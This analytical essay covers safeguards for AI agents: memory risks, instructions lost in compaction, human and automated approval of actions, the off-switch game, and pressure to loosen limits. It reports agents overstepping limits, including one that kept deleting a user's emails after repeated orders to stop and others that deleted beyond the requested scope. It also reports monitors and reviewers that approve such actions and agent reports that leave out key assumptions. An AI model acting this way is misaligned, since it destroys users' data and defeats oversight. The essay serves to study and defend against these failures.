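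One study tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two streams of about 4,000 synthetic messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. The rate of memory-induced violations typically rose as the memory grew. On the synthetic streams, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search the whole history for items similar to the current question. The rate for a design that returns only the most recent items stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the messages before storing them generally did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

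Summaries added another risk. In one case, a summary had condensed two emails about severance pay, one for £15,000 and one for £25,000, into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Some other failures resemble a misread goal more closely. A student asked the registrar's assistant to confirm that a course waiver was now approved. The assistant found an old approval in its memory, declared the waiver approved and said it had updated the records.

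These rates are too high, because the language model that judged the answers flagged too many. A person checked 855 pairs of answers, agreed with 81 of the 161 that the judge had labelled as memory-induced violations, and found none that it had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes don't depend on how much the agent remembers, so these mistakes would raise the whole curve without creating a trend. That is plausible for most of the mistakes, but the judge sometimes mistook a user's own data for somebody else's, which could happen more often when there is more of that data to retrieve.

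The rates also don't measure how often violations would happen in ordinary use. One of the two sets of questions was deliberately hard, containing only harmless requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a trial run. Testing on these makes differences easier to see. On the other set, which the researchers drew at random, violations were rarer but still increased with memory.

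The researchers also tested agents that keep notes in files, using OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw. A typical test began with a note the agent had written about how to run a health check on some software, and following the note exposed passwords. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. They checked the agent's output and files for the passwords, so this part needed no judge. Violations increased with the amount of surrounding text in all seven combinations of model and platform, most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, or about two and six failures in 20 test cases. No agent pointed out that the procedure was unsafe.

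This second experiment is weaker evidence for starting afresh. The dangerous note was present with or without the surrounding text, so the experiment measured the effect of having more to read. A long record from a single task might distract an agent just as much. The experiment still shows how a bad procedure can survive in a file and go unquestioned in a later session.

### What forgetting erases

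Forgetting can also remove what kept an agent safe, as it apparently did in the Yue incident. The screenshots that Willison describes show Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 to stop while it went on issuing commands. One command, which the agent labelled the "nuclear option", was to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails.

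The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes to Yue herself the explanation that compaction removed her instruction, which may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected a standing instruction to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. If one remained, the agent still had a general encouragement to act after losing her specific rule against it.

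Starting each task afresh wouldn't have saved her emails, because the agent lost the rule in the middle of a task. It could also have made the next task riskier, because the agent would have started without the rule it wrote after the incident. According to TechBriefly, the agent admitted that it had violated her instructions and saved a rule in its memory against bulk operations on email without explicit approval. That rule is only an instruction, though, and the agent might ignore or lose it too.

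Rules like Yue's are easily lost in compaction. Wang and colleagues placed single rules in records of about 100,000 tokens and found that 17% survived compaction, averaged over the methods they tested. Rules about how to go about a task survived least often. Stating that a rule was important helped somewhat, raising survival with one method from 24.4% to 38.3%, and rules near the end of the record usually survived more often than those at the start. Rules survived much more often in shorter records. In one set of agent records, about 90% survived when the record was 10,000 tokens long.

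Salle and colleagues found a far higher survival rate, 81%, in 44 real coding sessions. The difference is probably due to the test material. Wang and colleagues inserted each rule once, usually at the very beginning, and built many of their records by joining separate conversations on similar topics. In a real session, the user's instructions usually relate to the work in progress, so a summary of the work is more likely to mention them. Even in the real sessions, however, summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

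### Keeping the rules and discarding the rest

An agent can discard most of its history and still keep the user's rules. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message as it arrived and copy any rules to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. More than 90% of the rules survived. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would follow them, the share of correct choices rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar method called Constraint Pinning. It also cites work by Gamage in which agents increasingly broke prohibitions as a conversation went on, even without compaction. Keeping a rule in the record is therefore necessary but may not be enough. In the inbox experiment, too, some agents deleted emails even after the researchers had restated the rule.

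The same approach could work between tasks. On the shared drive, a designer might sort what the agent could carry over like this:

| What could carry over | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The manager's rule "never delete anything in Accounts" | Keep it where the agent can't edit it |
| Her correction "I only meant temporary files" | Keep her exact words, along with the request they corrected |
| The agent's note "the manager wants old files gone" | Discard it |
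| Access to the accounts, granted for one job | Withdraw it when the job ends |
| The agent's list of what each folder contains | Rebuild it each time |

The main distinction is between state that restricts the agent and state that permits it to do more. Let *P* be the set of actions that the permissions allow a fresh agent, and *P*ₘ the set they allow once it has its memory. If the harness ensures that

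*P*ₘ ⊆ *P*

then nothing the agent remembers can make the worst possible outcome worse. A mistaken memory could still lead it to choose a harmful action within *P*, which is a reason to discard the agent's own conclusions as well. Restrictions can also be wrong. If the agent turned one complaint into "never delete anything", it would be harmless and useless from then on.

The source of a memory also matters. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that stored material can become "silently authoritative", so that a passing remark later looks like established knowledge. Suppose a colleague with no authority over the old accounts mentions that they could probably go. The memory system might condense this to "the old accounts can go", with no sign that the speaker lacked authority. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study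 in which this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In that study, labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Rules and facts also need a way to expire. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" should lapse once she tells the agent to go ahead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes another study in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that removed contradicted entries stayed accurate.

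A designer can also let the agent keep its memories but check them before each use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that predicts from the question and the retrieved memories whether the agent will commit a violation. If it predicts one, the harness can remove the suspect memories or have the agent answer without memory. The monitor caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar's, but its other scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. A false alarm may do little harm if it only makes the agent answer one question without memory.

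### What memory is worth

Ding and colleagues argue that memory saves an agent from repeating work, lets it adapt to a particular user or project, and allows it to improve without further training. Some jobs are impossible without memory. A support agent can't follow a customer's complaint over several weeks if it forgets the complaint between sessions, although the harness could store the case file and leave out the agent's impressions of it. Companies also have an obvious reason to keep memory in their products, since without it users would have to explain their preferences again each time.

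The benefit of starting afresh depends on the task. In the text games that Liu used to study handovers, a stateless agent would have had to work out the hidden rules from scratch in every round. Forgetting is a serious drawback in tasks like these, where the agent has to discover something that nobody can tell it. Translating a letter or converting a file depends much less on the agent's earlier work.

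Experiments within single tasks suggest that the kind of memory matters more than the amount. When Salle and colleagues removed GPT-5.4's earlier reasoning before it wrote its summaries, its score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The same change did not lower Claude Opus 4.6's score. Giving agents a complete copy of their earlier record in a file improved no model's results and lowered those of GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to about 0.24. Anthropic has reported that clearing old tool results out of the record improved results on an internal search test by 29%. These figures concern what an agent keeps during a task, so they are only a rough guide to the value of memory between tasks.

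People can often supply the useful information that an agent's memory would hold. Suppose the manager spends ten minutes before each weekly clean-up explaining which folders matter. Over a year, this takes her nearly nine hours, and an agent with memory would spare her most of it. But she could instead write the explanation once, in a file that the agent reads at the start of every task and can't change. She would have to keep the file up to date, and it would leave out anything the agent had discovered by itself, but it wouldn't carry the agent's misreadings from one clean-up to the next.

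## Points where a person must approve

At an approval point, the harness stops the agent until a person or an automated reviewer allows it to continue. On the shared drive, the agent might have to show the manager its list of files before deleting any. She knows what she meant by "clear out", so she can catch a misreading that no permission rule anticipated. But she has to read the list, and people often approve such requests without much thought.

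### Five kinds of approval point

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Permissions are a control set in advance. A designer who wants a person to check the work itself has roughly five options.

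| Approval point | What the manager might see | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | "Delete 2019-tax.pdf?" | A single action that is plainly wrong | A wrong goal spread over hundreds of ordinary steps |
| A plan | "Delete every file unopened for a year" | A wrong goal, before it does any harm | Mistakes made after she approves |
| Irreversible actions only | "Permanently empty this folder?" | A misreading that is about to become permanent | Harm that nobody classed as irreversible |
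| Interrupting | The agent's activity as it happens | A misreading that unfolds slowly | Anything fast, or anything that happens while she is away |
| Reviewing afterwards | A report and the changed drive | Mistakes that leave a visible trace | Assumptions that the report leaves out |

Plans are the best place to catch an ambiguous request because they state the agent's interpretation. A plan exposes the ambiguity if it gives the one-year rule and names the affected folders, but not if it only says "Remove unneeded files." A plan is less useful against a lost instruction, because compaction can remove an exception after the manager has approved it. Her requirements may also change as she sees the work, which is one of the reasons *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives for keeping people involved during a task.

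An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions makes far fewer requests than one that asks before every action. But someone has to decide which actions are irreversible, and some steps that are reversible on their own cause permanent harm in combination.

Whether a person can stop an agent in time depends on how fast the agent acts and on what receives the order to stop. The agent that followed the Windows junctions did its damage in under two minutes. Summer Yue's orders to stop went to the model, which did not stop. A stop button that makes the harness end the session doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

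A review afterwards can't prevent harm, so it works best when someone can still undo the changes. The review also depends on what the agent reports. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent never told the user about, including assumptions it made when the requirements were incomplete. A truthful report of "2 terabytes freed" would leave out the one-year rule, which the manager needed to know.

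*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening to the same degree once such an action was visible. Approving a plan therefore seems to help mainly by preventing bad actions, and people still need another way to stop those that occur.

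### The off-switch game

A harness can force an agent to stop and ask, but an agent can also ask on its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it gains by doing so. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot wants to maximise that value but isn't sure what it is. It has three choices:

- Act without asking, which is worth *U*.
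- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting without approval is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the person knows which case it is and decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, or 6 more.

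In general, let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about *U*. With a person who always decides correctly, Δ is the smaller of two amounts: the expected benefit from the good cases (8 in the example) and the expected loss from the bad ones (6). It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. The robot doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey. It waits because the person's decision contains information about *U* that it doesn't have.

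The argument fails if the agent is overconfident. Suppose the robot believes the action is good with probability 0.999, although the true probability is still 0.8. It estimates that acting alone is worth 9.96 and asking a perfect reviewer is worth 9.99, so it expects to gain almost nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the person wrongly refuses 1% of good actions, it values asking at only 9.89 and acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the action's value should wait only if the person never errs.

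An agent that has misread its goal may well be sure it has read it correctly. The one on the shared drive had no doubt that the manager wanted the old files deleted, so it saw no reason to ask. Agents that consult the principal overstep less often, but the agents that most need checking may be the least likely to ask. That is a good reason for the harness to impose approval points instead of leaving them to the agent's judgement. *DelegationBench* (2026) also treats the need for permission as a separate reason to ask, which can arise even when the agent knows every relevant fact.

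Making an agent less certain also has a drawback. In the model, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies defers more but produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. For example, an agent that doubted everything about the shared drive would never finish clearing it.

### When the person errs or knows too little

The other assumption is that the person decides well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the person allows an action with probability

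π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, asking about the action in the example is worth about 5.6. With β at 100, it is worth about 1.6, and the robot would do better to act alone.

They also prove a general result for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random.

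In this model, a person allows any harmful action less than half the time, because approval becomes less likely as the harm increases. This is optimistic, since someone who approves by habit can allow nearly all harmful actions.

People may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who wants to delete some files with an agent's help. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

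| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks but doesn't tell her which code it has, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which earns the pair 1 on average. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. So always asking may not be the best policy, even when the person is perfectly rational.

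The remedy is to put more information in the request. If the agent tells her which code it has, she can approve only the two combinations that work, which makes always asking worth 2. For the shared drive, a request that names the tax folder is therefore much better than "May I delete 412 files?"

Both versions of the game assume that asking takes no time or effort and that the agent faces a single decision, but a real agent may ask hundreds of times a day.

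### What an imperfect reviewer is worth

The same example can show how much good an imperfect reviewer does. Let *c* be the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops and *f* the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks. The average value of the action is then

8 (1 − *f*) − 6 (1 − *c*)

Without a reviewer, it is 2. The table uses two catch rates from a study by Anthropic, 13.6% for people and 89% for an automated reviewer. The first column of values is for a reviewer that never blocks a good action, and the other columns are for reviewers that sometimes do.

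| Bad actions stopped | No good actions blocked | 10% blocked | 30% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 89% | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 13.6% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

A reviewer who stops 13.6% of bad actions adds only 0.8 to the value of acting alone, and blocking about one in ten good actions cancels that gain. In this example, a reviewer helps only if *c*, the share of bad actions blocked, is more than 4/3 of *f*, the share of good actions blocked. A reviewer who blocks both at the same rate always makes things worse. But the formula treats a blocked action as a total loss, and the agent can often find another way to do the job.

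The size of the possible harm also matters. If the bad outcome were worth −300 instead of −30, the action would be worth −52 without a reviewer and about −44 with the weaker one, so in both cases the agent would do better never to take it. With the stronger reviewer, the action would be worth 1.4. A weak approval point is therefore a poor substitute for removing the agent's permission to take actions that could do great damage.

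### The study of 1,053 testers

The two catch rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, an automated reviewer decides whether the agent may go ahead, so the user doesn't have to approve each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to approve or refuse an agent's commands as it worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that this was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

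Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had allowed, so adding testers as a second check would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's rate did not change. The testers' decline, usually called approval fatigue, would reduce the value of asking from 3.0 to 2.3 in the worked example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails. Some of the decline may have another cause, since testers who clicked through quickly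 would have reached 50 requests sooner.

If reviewers become less careful as they tire, asking them to approve fewer actions could stop more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, of which four are dangerous and evenly spread, and a person refuses 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Asking about every action would stop 0.32 dangerous actions on average. Asking about only 40 actions, chosen to include three of the four dangerous ones, would stop 0.51. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simulation that used 125 actions, where safety rises and then falls as the system sends more actions to a tiring reviewer. The paper calls for a study with real reviewers. It also reports that language models standing in for people agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

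### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic makes and sells the product that won, and the task was artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could do them little harm, and they had no request of their own to compare it with. They might well take more care at work.

The choice of commands also favoured the automated reviewer. A clearly dangerous command looks wrong whatever the user wanted, but a misread goal often leads to actions that would be fine under a different request, such as deleting a year-old file. The 89% therefore does not estimate how many misreadings the reviewer would stop. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automated review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

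Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests about single actions but reject 39% of plans, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans without paying any more attention. They may also reject plans just to refine them. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless with single actions, because most requests are probably harmless.

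The remaining evidence comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in these sessions from 0 to 10. Serious harm (7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

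These figures are closer to the question of misread goals, but the groups they compare aren't equivalent. Users could choose their mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if auto mode led to more flags on harmless work, its share of harmful sessions would fall without any improvement in safety. The grading model, like the reviewer, could also misjudge what the user had asked for.

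### People who read carefully and still approve

Another problem besides fatigue is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

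| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These were specialists doing their own job, but there were only 50 images. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The suggestions were simulated, so the effect's size may differ with real products. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes that automation bias is more likely when workload is high, tasks are complex or time is short, and that people can reduce it but not reliably eliminate it.

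An agent's request for approval is also a recommendation, since the agent has already decided that the action is a good idea. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice despite having information against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. An agent that asks only about irreversible actions could encourage errors of omission if the manager assumes that its other actions are safe.

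Reviewing finished work has similar problems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers made the agent's program break a less obvious requirement while still passing the automatic checks. Participants could edit the program and run their own tests, and they knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

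A program that neatly does the wrong thing resembles a misread request, so this study is more relevant to misreading than one about obviously dangerous commands. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. More frequent users of agents did no better. A visible failure may have briefly made participants more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These samples are small, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

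### How automated reviewers work

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex, in which a separate agent approves or refuses actions that would cross the sandbox boundary.

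Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions run without being checked first. Claude Code automatically allows reading and searching. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because users can review those through version control. A language model checks all other actions, including shell commands, in two stages. The first stage gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

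The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results of tool calls to protect the reviewer from instructions planted in them. Under its instructions, the reviewer must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a program's history, and the agent tries to delete branches on the remote server. The reviewer should block this because the user may have meant only the local ones. The same reasoning would protect the tax records on the shared drive.

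When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. This limits how long an agent with the wrong goal can keep trying other ways to pursue it.

Anthropic also runs the reviewer whenever an agent hands work to a sub-agent. In the sub-agent's session, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so a task the user never requested would look fully authorised. The reviewer therefore has to catch such a task at the handover.

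In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a program) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

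### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's misreading

Independent tests on ambiguous requests have produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks in which the goal was clear but its scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because the reviewer never saw file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Of the actions it did see, the reviewer let through 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. At those rates, asking the reviewer would be worth 1.2 in the worked example, less than acting alone. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the harder tasks and do not see a contradiction.

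In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of three products.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

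None of the three products blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Each product reviewed a different set of actions, taken by its own agent, so the table isn't a ranking of the products.

The researchers then looked at why the reviewers failed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, but under the benchmark's answer the agent may delete only the user's own files. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Neither the agent nor the reviewer could have known the rule, so the reviewer repeated the agent's mistake.

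A stronger reviewer didn't solve this. With larger models from the same companies, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more bad actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the larger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. Nine models, run through a common procedure in ten configurations, missed between 29% and 87% of the bad actions. The configuration that best separated good actions from bad ones still missed 29% of the bad ones and blocked 30% of the good ones.

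Using a different company's model as the reviewer may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), combining different families of models made their errors less correlated but did not remove their shared blind spot. These studies mostly used questions with fixed answers, so they are only indirect evidence about misread requests. Adding reviewers also doesn't supply missing information. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that three AI judges that all read the same document provide no more independent review than one.

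Reviewers made far fewer errors when the request stated the rule. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying which objects the agent could change, such as only files in the development area that belonged to the user and to one project. They had the same reviewers judge the same actions again. Misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. In the worked example, the value of asking would rise from at most 1.7 to at least 6.2. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

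Reviewers also need enough information to apply the rule. A command to cancel a job may contain only an ID number, and the job's owner may appear only in an earlier search result. When reviewers in the common procedure had the rule but not the search results, they missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they had both. Anthropic withholds these results to protect against attackers, which makes out-of-scope actions harder to catch.

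Some errors remained even when the reviewer understood the limit. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In its reasons, it usually mentioned that the action was reversible or small.

This is strong evidence that clear limits help, but it all comes from one benchmark with deliberately vague requests. The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answers, so they were always correct and complete, whereas a busy manager might forget to mention the accounts folder.

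The user knows things that no automated reviewer can work out from her request. It may be best to have her approve a short statement of scope at the start, when she is fresh, and let the automated reviewer check hundreds of actions against it. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with real users and their own requests.

### What approval costs

If the agent on the shared drive made 200 requests and the manager spent 15 seconds reading each one, she would lose 50 minutes. She would also have to be available when the requests came in, because an agent that stops for permission just after six in the evening may do nothing until morning.

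Checking too rarely can waste time as well. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed that people who check only at the end have to search the whole record for the first error, correct it and redo everything after it. They built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time, weighing each interruption against the work that an unnoticed error would spoil. In a test with 48 people, checks placed this way reduced task completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. So a few well-placed approval points can save time overall, at least when agents make frequent errors and people notice them.

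Automated review takes less of the user's time, but it requires extra computation for each action and sometimes blocks legitimate work. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that repeated false blocks may lead users to disable the reviewer. OpenAI notes that its reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, and should complement a well-designed sandbox rather than replace it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

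Anthropic also reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could well have this effect, because the agent can finish long tasks while the user does something else. But these users chose auto mode, and they may already have been more productive or had more routine work that suits an agent working alone. Some may also have started using agents more heavily at the same time for other reasons. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality, or the time colleagues spend checking them. The change of default in August 2026 could provide a better comparison, because it moved many people to auto mode who had not chosen it.

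## Why limits get loosened

Approving an agent's actions takes time, and the person approving them can usually turn off the requests. Permissions are often just as easy to widen. If people loosen every limit that slows an agent down, the limits will contain the harm from misread goals only for a while. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) argues that competition will always push people to loosen them.

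### Gwern's argument

Gwern was responding to the idea of tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score best. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports its calculation to a person, who decides what to do. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. A tool AI is an extreme case of a limited agent, because it can affect the world only when a person acts on its advice.

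Gwern's first premise is that agents are worth more to their users than tools that only give advice, just as people who ask for directions want to reach the destination. A person who checks every step also becomes the bottleneck as the other steps get faster. By Amdahl's law, if the person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times as fast.

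Suppose the agent on the shared drive needs 50 minutes for its own work, and the manager spends another 50 approving its requests. Dropping the approvals would make the job twice as fast. If a new model works ten times as fast, the job takes 55 minutes with approvals and 5 without, so dropping them would make it 11 times as fast. The manager still spends 50 minutes on approvals, but she has more to gain by dropping them.

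Gwern adds that people may eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human judgement at first won games, but from about 2007 more and more wins came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes. However, a chess program is given an exact definition of winning, whereas an agent has to interpret an instruction like "clear out", and the manager still knows what she meant by it however good the agent gets.

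The second premise is that agents are also better at learning and reasoning. A system that can choose actions can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice.

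From these premises, Gwern concludes that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. He accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift to agents in some places, "but the pressure will always be there". The more recent *Aren't AIs just tools?* likewise says that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

### Which limits the argument threatens

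Gwern's proof extends to any restriction on what an agent can do. Let *A* be the set of action sequences open to a limited agent, *B* the larger set open to it without the limit, and *U*(*s*) the value of a sequence *s* to the principal. Then

the largest *U*(*s*) in *B* ≥ the largest *U*(*s*) in *A*

Gwern's proof compares the best that each agent could do. For an agent with a misread goal, a larger set of options may only add worse ones, as it did on the shared drive once the agent could take more than three steps. Gwern states that his proof assumes the agent can learn when not to act. A buyer who doubts this has a reason to pay for predictability.

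Most limits are compatible with the second premise. Many of the actions Gwern lists, such as deciding which part of an image to examine, take place inside the system or its training. A developer can allow all of these without letting the system delete files.

Amdahl's law applies to limits that make an agent wait for a person, but others, such as an automatic spending cap, take almost no time. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where he argues that no firm could stay profitable with many people in the loop. That helps explain why losses mounted at the trading firm Knight Capital before anyone could find the fault. Competition had removed most of the human checks from trading, but US rules still required brokers to have automatic controls on their orders, and in 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate ones.

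If this is right, frequent requests for approval are likely to be the first limits dropped, and restrictions that agents rarely run into are likely to last longer. Drexler went further and expected narrow services to win on economic grounds. Gwern's essay refers readers to that forecast.

### What users do with their settings

Usage data from Claude Code fit the first half of that prediction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience, at a time when the product by default asked them to approve each action.

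| | Newer users | Experienced users |
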